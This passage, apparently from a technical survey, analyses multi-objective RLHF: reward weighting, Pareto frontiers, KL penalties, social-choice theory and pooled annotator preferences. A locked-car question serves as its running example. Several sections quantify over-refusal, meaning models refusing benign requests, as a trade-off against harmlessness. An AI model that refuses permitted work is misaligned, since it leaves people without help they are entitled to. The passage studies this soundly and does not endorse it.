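where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the best results so far. The factor approaches 2 after a large advance and is 0.5 after none. It is the same for every response in a batch, so it does not change the balance between objectives. With standard GRPO it should have no effect on the advantages at all, since dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Nevertheless, in a GRPO experiment with weights that favoured accuracy, the model trained with this factor was more accurate (85.0% against 83.2%), briefer (619 tokens against 701) and slightly clearer. Differences of this size may therefore be due to chance.

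The second method does change the weights. At each step it multiplies the weight of objective i by

exp(η Iᵢ / μ), where Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + … + ∇Jₙ),

and rescales the weights to add up to one. Here η is a step size and μ limits how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or agrees with the others. For the gradients (1, 0) and (−1.8, 2.4), the values of I are −0.8 and 7.2, so weight moves to the second objective and the first falls even faster. MGDA does the opposite. The only guarantee is that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded, which does not show that training reaches a stationary point.

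The method still worked well on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. With GRPO, it matched the best fixed weighting's accuracy of 83.6%, and its answers were clearer and shorter, averaging 650 tokens against at least 831 for the fixed weightings. With RLOO, another training algorithm, its answers were shorter and clearer but less accurate than those from the best fixed weighting. The weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2 during training, lower than in any of the fixed weightings. Movement along the frontier does not easily explain why answers got shorter with less weight on conciseness, so the fixed-weight models had probably stopped inside the frontier.

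### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing methods are too cautious, because reaching a better policy may require one objective to fall for a while before the others can rise substantially. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), therefore discounts a loss on one objective when the others gain enough.

PLC calculates an advantage for every objective at each token. Suppose objective k has a negative advantage and the other objectives have a positive combined advantage S. PLC then multiplies the negative advantage by

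m = 2 / (1 + e^(S/τ)),

where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the discount sets in. In every other case m is 1. PLC then takes the usual weighted sum of the advantages and trains on the result.

Suppose the objectives have equal weights, τ = 0.5, and a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. An ordinary weighted sum gives 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the token. PLC multiplies the negative advantage by 0.24, which raises the sum to 0.38 and makes the token more likely. If the harmlessness advantage is −2, the weighted sum is −0.5, but PLC still gives 0.26. At τ = 0.05, the negative advantage has almost no effect, whatever its size. A very dangerous response can then become more likely because it is somewhat more helpful than average, which is a serious drawback if one of the objectives is safety.

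Leniency also changes where training settles. Suppose the car model has a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, a very low temperature, no KL penalty and only A and B to choose from. If it gives A with probability p, then A's helpfulness advantage is 1 − p and B's harmlessness advantage is p. PLC ignores negative advantages, so A's weighted advantage is 0.7(1 − p) and B's is 0.3p. These are equal at p = 0.7, so the model settles at (0.7, 0.3). This point is on the old frontier, and Tchebycheff scalarisation selects it with the same weights. PLC reaches it without crossing a valley.

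Tan and colleagues define the trap they want to escape as a point where the weighted gradients cancel, even though some direction would still improve every objective but one, which it would worsen. This definition is too broad because it includes points already on the frontier. The even mix of A and B is one such point when the weights are equal, since more instructions would raise helpfulness and lower harmlessness.

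Their first theorem states that PLC's update is not zero at such a point, so the model moves. To show that the weighted sum then improves, they assume that the sum curves upwards in the direction of the update. This can be true at a saddle, where the sum rises in some directions and falls in others, but not at a local peak, which is the case the valley argument describes. Random noise in ordinary training can also move a model off a saddle.

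The second theorem is that PLC's updates eventually come arbitrarily close to zero. Its proof assumes that advantages approach zero near the optimum, but in the car example A still has advantages of 0.3 and −0.3 at the 70% mix. Neither theorem shows that the final policy is on the frontier.

The experimental results are stronger. Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate the responses from 0 to 10. PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, ahead of GAPO (5.18 and 8.87) and parameter averaging (4.03 and 8.33). It also scored higher than both methods on the two reward models used in training. When the researchers varied the weights, PLC's curve lay outside those of the competing methods.

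The judge and the reward models did not measure quite the same thing. The judge rated PLC more harmless than either of two models trained on a single reward, but the harmlessness reward model scored one of those two far higher than PLC, at 1.12 against 0.18. The effect of the temperature is also erratic. For humour and helpfulness, the two rewards totalled 2.68 and 2.72 at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.05, then 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. A higher temperature brings PLC closer to an ordinary weighted sum, so the total would probably decline more smoothly if leniency were the main cause.

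### Reaching the frontier or moving it

Tan and colleagues write that PLC pushes the Pareto frontier upwards, but their plots show the empirical front moving. They acknowledge that the true frontier is unknown, and they measure distance from a substitute built from the best results of all the methods tested. PLC changes how training combines advantages but leaves the reward models, prompts and network unchanged, so any policy it finds was already attainable. When the researchers removed the leniency, which turned PLC into a form of weighted sum, the rewards levelled off at lower values. The most likely explanation is that training with the weighted sum stopped short of the frontier and PLC got closer to it.

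The summary experiment with RACO shows how large such gains can be. For each pair of summaries, Chen and colleagues calculated the sigmoid of the difference between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, then averaged the results separately for quality and conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. On these pairs the two scores add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. On the remaining pairs the same summary wins on both counts, and each score can approach 1. If the test pairs have the same proportions, the two averages can total at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. A model that starts at 0.5 on both, for a total of 1, can improve both averages considerably by learning the pairs on which the labels agree, but this does not raise the limit of 1.4.

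An improvement on every score shows that the earlier model was inside the frontier, but does not by itself show that the frontier moved. Methods that handle conflicting gradients should help most when a model is far from the frontier. *Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports limited gains with two instruction-tuned models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whenever their answers became shorter, their accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the models had either reached their limits during earlier training or lacked the capacity to learn both objectives, and that further training of this kind would be unlikely to solve either problem.

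## Why reweighting cannot pass a fixed frontier, and when there is no trade-off

Suppose a developer has found the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the average rewards, with a positive weight on every objective. Could a different weighting produce a policy that dominates it? Call the developer's policy π, and suppose that some other available policy π′ dominates it. Then each difference Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) is zero or more, and at least one is greater than zero. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding them up gives

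w₁(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) + … + wₙ(Jₙ(π′) − Jₙ(π)) > 0,

so π′ has a larger weighted sum than π. But π has the largest sum of all the available policies, so π′ cannot exist.

In the locked-car example, response A (full instructions) scores (1, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness, B (a refusal) scores (0, 1), and C (a vague description) scores (0.4, 0.4). With equal weights, their weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so no mix of the three can exceed 0.5. A policy at (0.6, 0.5) would dominate the even mix of A and B, which scores (0.5, 0.5), but its weighted sum would be 0.55, so no mix of these responses can reach it.

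Changing the weights cannot make such a policy available, because the attainable set does not depend on them. This holds even if the weights vary during training or a Lagrange multiplier sets them, because training still ends with one of the available policies. Luo and Pappas use the same contradiction to prove their theorem about other formulas based on the averages, so replacing the weighted sum with one of those formulas does not move the frontier either.

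Qiu and colleagues study the Pareto suboptimality gap, which measures how far a policy is from the frontier. It is the smallest amount that must be added to each of the policy's scores so that no frontier policy beats it on every objective. A model that always gives C has a gap of 0.1, because adding 0.1 to both its scores gives (0.5, 0.5), the scores of an even mix of A and B. Qiu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when the policy is weakly Pareto optimal. Reweighting can close the gap for a model inside the frontier, but it cannot move the model past the frontier.

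### What has to stay fixed

The proof compares policies from one set by one list of averages. It therefore applies only while five things stay the same.

| What stays the same | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| The policies | A larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot |
| The prompts | The developer removes questions on which the rewards conflict |
| The reward definitions | A new harmlessness model gives vague advice about locks a higher score |
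| The information available to the model | The chatbot learns whether the person asking owns the car |
| The KL budget | The developer lets the policy move further from the reference model |

Some of these changes raise the scores without improving the model. If a developer removes the car question from the test prompts, the averages may go up, but the chatbot will answer drivers and thieves as before.

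Developers can also change the KL budget by accident when they adjust the weights. With β = 0.25 and a reference model that finds A, B and C equally likely, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give average scores of (0.475, 0.475). Weights of 1 and 1 express the same priorities but give (0.482, 0.482). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that only the ratio of the reward to β matters. Doubling the weights therefore has the same effect as halving β. The policy's divergence from the reference model rises from 0.016 to 0.056, so the higher scores come from a larger KL budget. A plot of helpfulness against harmlessness would not show the larger budget, so the new weights would seem to have moved the frontier.

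### When one policy is best on every objective

There is no trade-off if a single policy attains the ideal point. Qiu and colleagues observe that such a policy generally does not exist, since the rewards often conflict. Exactly when one exists depends on whether there is a KL penalty.

Without a penalty, and with all stochastic policies available, one can take each prompt separately. A policy's average score on a prompt is

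Σ π(y|x) · rᵢ(x, y), summed over the responses y.

For each reward, a policy's expected score on a prompt is an average of the responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore cannot exceed the highest score, and equals it only if the policy gives all its probability to responses with that score. A policy that is best on every objective must therefore, on every prompt, give only responses that have the top score on every reward. This is possible exactly when every prompt has at least one such response, and a policy that always gives one then attains the ideal point.

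The car question fails this test because A is best for helpfulness and B is best for harmlessness. One such prompt is enough to create a trade-off, but the trade-off is small if the prompt is rare. If the car question made up one prompt in a thousand and every other prompt had a response that was best on both rewards, switching from B to A would change each average reward by only 0.001.

Now suppose that each objective carries the same KL penalty, so that objective i is E[rᵢ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Its optimal policy is

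πᵢ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x).

This optimum is unique, by the same argument as for the weighted sum, so two objectives can share it only if π₁ = π₂. Setting the two formulas equal, cancelling π₀ and taking logarithms gives

r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = β log(Z₁(x) / Z₂(x)).

The right-hand side does not contain y, so the two rewards can differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, at least for responses that the reference model might give. Rafailov and colleagues call such rewards equivalent and prove the converse, that they lead to the same optimal policy. The extra term multiplies e^(r/β) by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and dividing by Z cancels that factor.

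This condition is much stricter, and even two rewards that rank all responses in the same order can fail it. Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model finds equally likely. The first reward puts them one point apart, and the second puts them two points apart in the same direction. With β = 1, the first penalised objective is highest when the policy gives the better response 73% of the time, and the second is highest at 88%. Going from 73% to 88% raises the second objective by 0.083 and lowers the first by 0.067. Both average rewards rise, so the objectives conflict only over how far the policy should move from the reference model to increase them.

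Replacing the divergence penalty with a cap would remove this particular conflict, because both rewards favour the same response up to the cap. In general, if r₁ equals a positive constant times r₂ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, the two average rewards rise and fall together, whatever policies are available.

Huang and colleagues propose to resolve the conflict by rewriting prompts. Their ideal policy maximises each reward minus the same KL penalty, for all rewards at once. By the derivation above, such a policy exists only under the stricter condition that the rewards are equivalent, which leaves effectively one reward. Rewriting prompts may reduce the conflict, but it is unlikely to make the two rewards differ by the same amount on every response.

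### A better compromise for the locked car

Suppose the chatbot could give a fourth response to the car question, D, which offers to find a locksmith who will check that the driver owns the car. D scores (0.8, 0.8). If helpfulness has weight w, the weighted scores are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.8 for D, so D wins for every w between 0.2 and 0.8. D also dominates C and the even mix of A and B. A model that always gives C has the same scores as before, but its Pareto suboptimality gap rises from 0.1 to 0.4 because adding D moves the frontier outward.

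No choice of weights could have produced D's scores while A, B and C were the only responses. But if the network could already produce D and almost never did, training that made D common would move the model towards an existing frontier.

D does not end the conflict. Moving from D to A still gains 0.2 points of helpfulness and loses 0.8 points of harmlessness, and moving from D to B does the reverse. But the trade-off matters much less to people with moderate priorities, since only someone who puts more than 80% of the weight on one objective would now choose A or B. A response at (0.99, 0.99) would satisfy everyone except those who put more than 99% of the weight on one objective. Only a response at (1, 1) would end the conflict, and it would have to help the driver as much as full instructions do while giving a thief no more than a refusal does.

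With a KL penalty, even this response would leave some conflict between the rewards, so the weights would still matter, though much less. Suppose the new response replaces D, β is 0.25, and the reference model gives all four responses equal probability. A model trained only for helpfulness gives the new response and full instructions 47% of the time each, because both earn the same helpfulness reward. With equal weights on the two rewards, the model gives the new response 73% of the time and full instructions 10%.

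### Telling prompts apart

A model can also face a trade-off because it lacks information about which situation it is in. Suppose two prompts are equally common, one benign and one harmful, and the model can either help or refuse.

| Prompt | Help | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmful | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

A model that can tell the prompts apart can help with the benign one and refuse the harmful one, for an average of (0.5, 1). If it can't tell them apart, it must help with both at the same probability h, which scores (h, 1 − h/2). Helping half the time therefore gives (0.5, 0.75). Maximising a weighted sum makes this model refuse everything if the weight on helpfulness is below 1/3 and help with everything if it is above. Choosing randomly between helping and refusing can reach the points in between, but neither this nor changing the weights can reach (0.5, 1).

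The more discerning model still faces a trade-off, because it can score above 0.5 for helpfulness only by helping with the harmful prompt. This trade-off depends on how the developer defines helpfulness. If refusing a harmful request also scored 1 for helpfulness, the conflict would come entirely from the inability to tell the prompts apart. The discerning model would attain (1, 1), while the other model would still have to choose between refusing benign requests and helping with harmful ones.

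Between these extremes, a model might have a signal that correctly identifies either kind of prompt with probability q. If the model refuses whenever the signal indicates harm, its scores under the original definition are (0.5, (1 + q)/2). Helpfulness stays at 0.5, while harmlessness is 0.75 with a useless signal (q = 0.5), 0.9 when q = 0.8, and 0.95 when q = 0.9.

Better information of this kind cannot make the frontier worse. A model with a 90% signal can imitate one with an 80% signal by randomly reversing its signal one time in eight, so it can attain everything the other model can. The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source more informative than another if, for every set of actions and losses, it makes it possible to attain every list of expected losses that the other does. Each list has one entry for each state of the world, such as the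 prompt being harmful. He proved that with two states this is true exactly when adding noise to the stronger signal can produce the weaker one. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the theorem for any number of states and adds another equivalent condition, that people do at least as well with the more informative source whatever losses they want to avoid and whatever they believe beforehand.

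Many pairs of signals are not comparable in this way. For example, a cautious filter might flag every harmful prompt but also half of the benign ones, while a permissive filter might flag half of the harmful prompts and no benign ones. Refusing every flagged prompt gives (0.25, 1) with the cautious filter and (0.75, 0.75) with the permissive one. The two frontiers cross at about (0.5, 0.83), so switching filters moves the frontier outwards in one part and inwards in another, and the choice between them depends on the developer's priorities.

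Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish better discrimination from a greater readiness to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals on two sets of test prompts, HarmBench and XSTest. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, its discriminability is

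d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.56. One that refuses 97% and 25% has the same d′, so it is only quicker to refuse. If it refused 97% and 10%, d′ would be 3.16. The study's main finding is that system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, affect the readiness to refuse more than they affect d′. This suggests that they mostly move a model along a curve. *RISA* (2026), which presents a method for correcting refusals, found a similar trade-off when varying its refusal threshold. A higher threshold could slightly reduce refusals of harmless prompts, but it could also reduce safety on harmful ones.

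A driver and a thief may type the same question about a locked car. No amount of training can teach a model to tell them apart from the text alone, so the frontier moves only if the model gets more information, such as who owns the car. If their messages differ but the model fails to detect the difference, better training of the same network might fix that.

### Is the argument true by definition?

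By definition, no available policy can pass the frontier, because the frontier consists of the attainable vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. But the definition does not determine which interventions change the attainable set. Adding response D or improving the signal changes it, while changing the weights does not. A developer whose model cannot distinguish benign prompts from harmful ones therefore has no reason to search for weights that would give (0.5, 1), and should instead work on improving the model's ability to distinguish them.

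If new weights raise every score, either the earlier model was inside the frontier or something besides the weights changed. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes its training as expanding the Pareto front, which it defines for each prompt as the undominated samples in an admissible set. Training can discover more of that front, but it cannot expand the front unless the admissible set changes.

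The true frontier of a language model remains unknown because training cannot supply an upper bound. Training gives a weighted sum that some policy has reached, but another policy may score higher with the same weights. Knowing the highest attainable sum for many sets of weights would bound the frontier from outside. The closed-form solution does not remove the difficulty, because calculating Z exactly means adding up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

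A measured curve can lie below the true frontier, as an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and plotted reward against KL divergence. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, so they could measure it directly, which they note is not possible in real applications. DPO scored higher at every level of divergence than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO's curve was not the frontier, but a researcher with only the PPO results could easily have thought it was.

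Sampling more responses from one model has a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues drew 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt and found that larger samples did not raise the ceiling on helpfulness for safety prompts. They concluded that the prompt limits the attainable rewards. However, if a model gives an excellent response to a prompt once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples will miss it 94% of the time, even though a different policy could give that response every time.

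## Compromise between people who want different things

The proof that reweighting cannot produce a result beyond a fixed frontier holds whatever the scores measure. The scores can be the utilities of people or groups, where a person's utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers. The weights then set how much each person or group counts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) gave a reason to use a weighted sum for this purpose. His theorem makes three assumptions about preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, as a stochastic policy does to each response.

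First, each person's preferences meet the axioms of expected-utility theory. They rank every pair of lotteries, they are transitive, they do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and they are independent of common parts: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Second, the social preference, which ranks lotteries on behalf of everyone, meets the same axioms. Third, it respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too. Under these assumptions, the social preference maximises

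W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's expected utility and every weight is positive.

In outline, the proof starts from the axioms, which make each person's utility, and society's, linear in the probabilities. If two lotteries give everyone the same utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, so W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A function of that list that is also linear under mixing must be a weighted sum of the utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference.

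Convexity guarantees that every frontier point maximises some weighted sum, but a society could still use different weights for different sets of options. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out by requiring the same weights for every choice, though it doesn't determine what they are. Compromising this way means choosing the weights, and with them a point on the frontier.

### Objections to the weighted sum

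The axioms leave open the zero point and unit of each person's utility, so the weights mean little until the utilities are on a common scale. Equal weights treat people equally only if one unit means the same for everyone. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in each other's positions, with each other's tastes. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem only represent preferences between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is. If they are right, the theorem doesn't establish that society should maximise total well-being.

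A second objection concerns fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the first patient gets the kidney, the second does, or a coin toss decides. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. But a society that is indifferent between the two patients and still prefers the toss violates the independence axiom. One can defend the axiom by counting a fair procedure as part of the outcome, but if outcomes can include anything people care about, the axioms rule out very little.

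The same disagreement arises in reinforcement learning. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) consider two actions that each serve only one objective. They favour choosing between them at random with equal probability, because this is best for the worse-off objective. Under an equally weighted sum of the objectives, this mix scores no higher than always taking one of the two actions.

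People may also agree for incompatible reasons. Two neighbours might both want to take a boundary dispute to court because each is 90% sure of winning. If a win is worth 1, a defeat −1 and the fees cost each of them 0.5, both expect to gain 0.3, yet their actual results always add up to −1. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Without that assumption, a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can favour a lawsuit that society could not justify under any single estimate of the odds.

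Finally, someone may be unable to rank two options. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out that the founders of expected-utility theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern, questioned the axiom that a person can compare any two options. If we drop only that axiom, a person's preferences correspond to several utilities at once, and the person clearly prefers an option only if it is better on all of them. Drago and colleagues therefore let annotators label two options as incomparable. This preserves information about conflicts that a forced choice would hide, but it makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, a model of such labels cannot both behave sensibly in extreme cases and have a convex loss.

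### What pooled feedback does

RLHF normally collects comparisons instead of utilities and pools them without recording who made them. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to a question and 40% prefer answer Y. The Bradley-Terry model turns these shares into a reward gap of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

If the reference model finds both answers equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of X become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives X about 98% of the time. With β = 1 it would give X 60% of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 0.1, a majority of 51% gets its answer 60% of the time, and a majority of 90% gets it almost always.

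The same data could come from annotators who agree but are unsure, each picking X six times in ten. Giving X almost every time would then be reasonable. But if the annotators disagree, giving X almost every time means that two-fifths of them almost never get the answer they want. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is.

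Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for poorer students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and each lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

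If the poorer students gained only 3 points, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.2, so leaving it out would be right. Yet the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however much of it there is. They also show that pooled comparisons give the right ranking when the hidden differences affect every response independently and in the same way. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the grant matters far more to one group than to the other.

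With more than two responses, pooled training does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. Their proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score. Suppose there is a third answer, Z, which everyone considers worst. The 60% group ranks the answers X, Y, Z, and the 40% group ranks them Y, X, Z. If the smaller group falsely claims to prefer Z to X, the counts change as follows:

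| Answer | Borda count, honest rankings | Borda count, after the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0 | 0.2 |

With honest rankings, X wins. After the false claim, the reward model scores Y about 0.3 above X, and with β = 0.1 the policy gives Y about 95% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way. An honest minority that preferred Z to X would produce the same result, so the outcome also depends on which other responses are in the data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions one partial remedy, a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that limits the influence of near-duplicate responses.

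Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, leaving out whether each annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to provoke one. For a version of their model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the figure was 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The researchers did not measure how a chatbot trained on these reward models would behave.

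### When pooling overrules everyone

In the cases so far, pooling has favoured one group over another, which a policy on the frontier can also do. Pooling can also produce a reward that contradicts a preference everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that such a model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a large class of other convex losses, can rank response b above response a even though every annotator prefers a.

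For example, three responses might score (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) for detail and warmth. 60% of people value both qualities equally, with weights of (1, 1), and rank the responses in that order. The other 40% dislike detail but like warmth somewhat, with weights of (−1, 0.5), and rank them in reverse. Each response also has a near twin with 0.001 less detail and 0.002 more warmth. Everyone prefers each twin to the original, the first group by 0.001 and the second by 0.002.

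Fitting a single pair of weights to all the rankings gives about 0.27 for detail and 0.01 for warmth. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer the first response to the second and the second to the third, and detail alone explains both preferences. The fitted reward therefore places each twin below its original. Correcting this would worsen the fit on the larger differences, while ranking the twins wrongly barely worsens it because each twin's score is so close to its original's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the general proof also relies on a pair of responses that differ only by a vanishing amount.

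The theorem shows that such errors are possible but not that they are common or large. It also assumes that the reward model is limited in the scores it can give. If it could give each response any score, the ranking would follow the Borda count, which always respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues argue that this assumption fits practice, because a language model's reward is often a weighted sum of features from its last layer. But the theorem treats those features as fixed, while training usually changes them.

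Another proposed rule always respects unanimity and returns the majority's ranking whenever there is a consistent one that the reward model can represent. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that broke these two conditions less often than Bradley-Terry on real and synthetic data. If a policy trained on pooled feedback gives a response that everyone likes less than an available alternative, the policy is inside the Pareto frontier, and better pooling can help everyone.

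### Other rules for combining groups

A developer who knows each group's utilities can choose a rule for compromise openly instead of accepting whatever pooling produces. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the average reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual KL penalty. To find the groups, its algorithm first assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' choices, and repeats. Then, at each step of policy training, it identifies the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

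Max-min and the weighted sum belong to the same family. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine rewards with the weighted p-norm

(α₁z₁^p + … + αₙzₙ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where zᵢ is the reward for group or objective i and αᵢ is its weight. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p falls, low rewards matter more, and at p = −∞ only the lowest one counts.

The 60/40 example shows what difference the exponent makes. Suppose people score 1 when they get their preferred answer and 0 otherwise, the weights equal the groups' shares of the population, and there is no KL penalty except in the pooled model. If the policy gives X with probability q, the larger group averages q and the smaller group 1 − q. Applied to these averages, the rules select the following points:

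| Rule | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (p = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry with β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Weighted geometric mean (the limit at p = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p = −1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Max-min (p = −∞) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For finite p below 1, the odds of X are (0.6/0.4)^(1/(1 − p)). The pooled model's odds are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), so in this example β has the same effect as 1 − p. A developer who lowers β to get more reward also moves the policy from proportional representation towards majority rule, perhaps without intending to.

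Every point in the table lies on the same straight frontier. The weighted sum favours the larger group completely. Max-min ignores the groups' sizes, so it would give the same even split if only 1% wanted Y. This protects small minorities, but it also gives a few people with unusual demands as much influence as everyone else combined.

Max-min also needs more information about utilities than the weighted sum. Adding 0.5 to all of the smaller group's scores would not affect the weighted sum's choice, but max-min would then give X 75% of the time, because the smaller group would seem better off. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so someone has to decide which scores represent equal well-being. P-norms have the same problem and generally require nonnegative rewards.

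Xiong and Singh optimise a chosen p-norm through a series of weighted sums. They define a target set of reward vectors that score highly enough, find the direction from the current policy's rewards to that set, and use it as the next set of weights. In practice they combine existing models' probabilities during decoding, so changing the exponent requires no retraining. For helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights and p = 0.5, their policy ended 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.078 for parameter averaging and 0.103 for combining probabilities with fixed weights. For harmlessness and humour, it did about as well as the fixed-weight combination in some tests. Some advantage was to be expected, because the competing methods were not designed to reach this target.

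The same approach can handle groups that weigh the objectives differently. Each group has its own target set, and training moves the policy towards the region where all the sets overlap. In the 60/40 example, if each group insists on an average of at least 0.4, any q from 0.4 to 0.6 satisfies both. If each insists on at least 0.7, no policy satisfies both, and the closest one gives each answer half the time.

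In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead look for changes that help badly served groups without making any group worse off than under a baseline model. This standard favours no group in principle, but it protects any advantage the baseline already gives. If the baseline is the pooled policy that gives X 98% of the time, and everyone must get answers from the same policy, no change meets the standard and the smaller group stays at 0.02.

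### When compromise leaves everyone better off

Compromise can help everyone if the outcome without it is inside the frontier. Suppose two groups disagree about two questions, and each group cares more about a different one. Each gains 3 points from getting its preferred answer to the question it cares about more and 1 point from getting it on the other. Tossing a coin for each question gives both groups an average of 2 points. If each group instead decides the question it cares about more, both get 3. Pooled comparisons would not reveal this exchange, because they record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them.

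The alternative may also be no agreement, which could leave two organisations with no shared model and a score of 0 each. Any policy that gives each of them something is then an improvement, and the result depends on what each side can get alone. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without an agreement. In the X and Y example, this gives an even split if both sides would otherwise have nothing. If the first side could get 0.5 alone, the solution gives X 75% of the time, so both sides still gain but the first gets more because it needs the agreement less.

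Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that pooling preferences poorly can also produce a policy that could be improved for everyone. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with conflicting preferences and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B. As one group grew from half the annotators to ten times the size of the other, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The table shows win rates against the original model for policies trained on the 10:1 mixture and for max-min policies.

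| Dataset | Pooled, larger group | Max-min, larger group | Pooled, smaller group | Max-min, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0% | 57.8% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

Both groups did better with max-min on all three datasets. But the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, and the larger group's gains could easily be due to chance. On each dataset, at least one model trained on a less extreme mixture served the larger group slightly better than max-min did. The smaller group's gains are more convincing because they are 10 to 15 points on every dataset.

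Chakraborty and colleagues also present an impossibility theorem for RLHF with a single reward. It gives a lower bound on how much worse the resulting model serves a group than a model trained only for that group would. This bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Max-min also produces a single policy, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between groups that want opposite answers.

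### Giving each person a different answer

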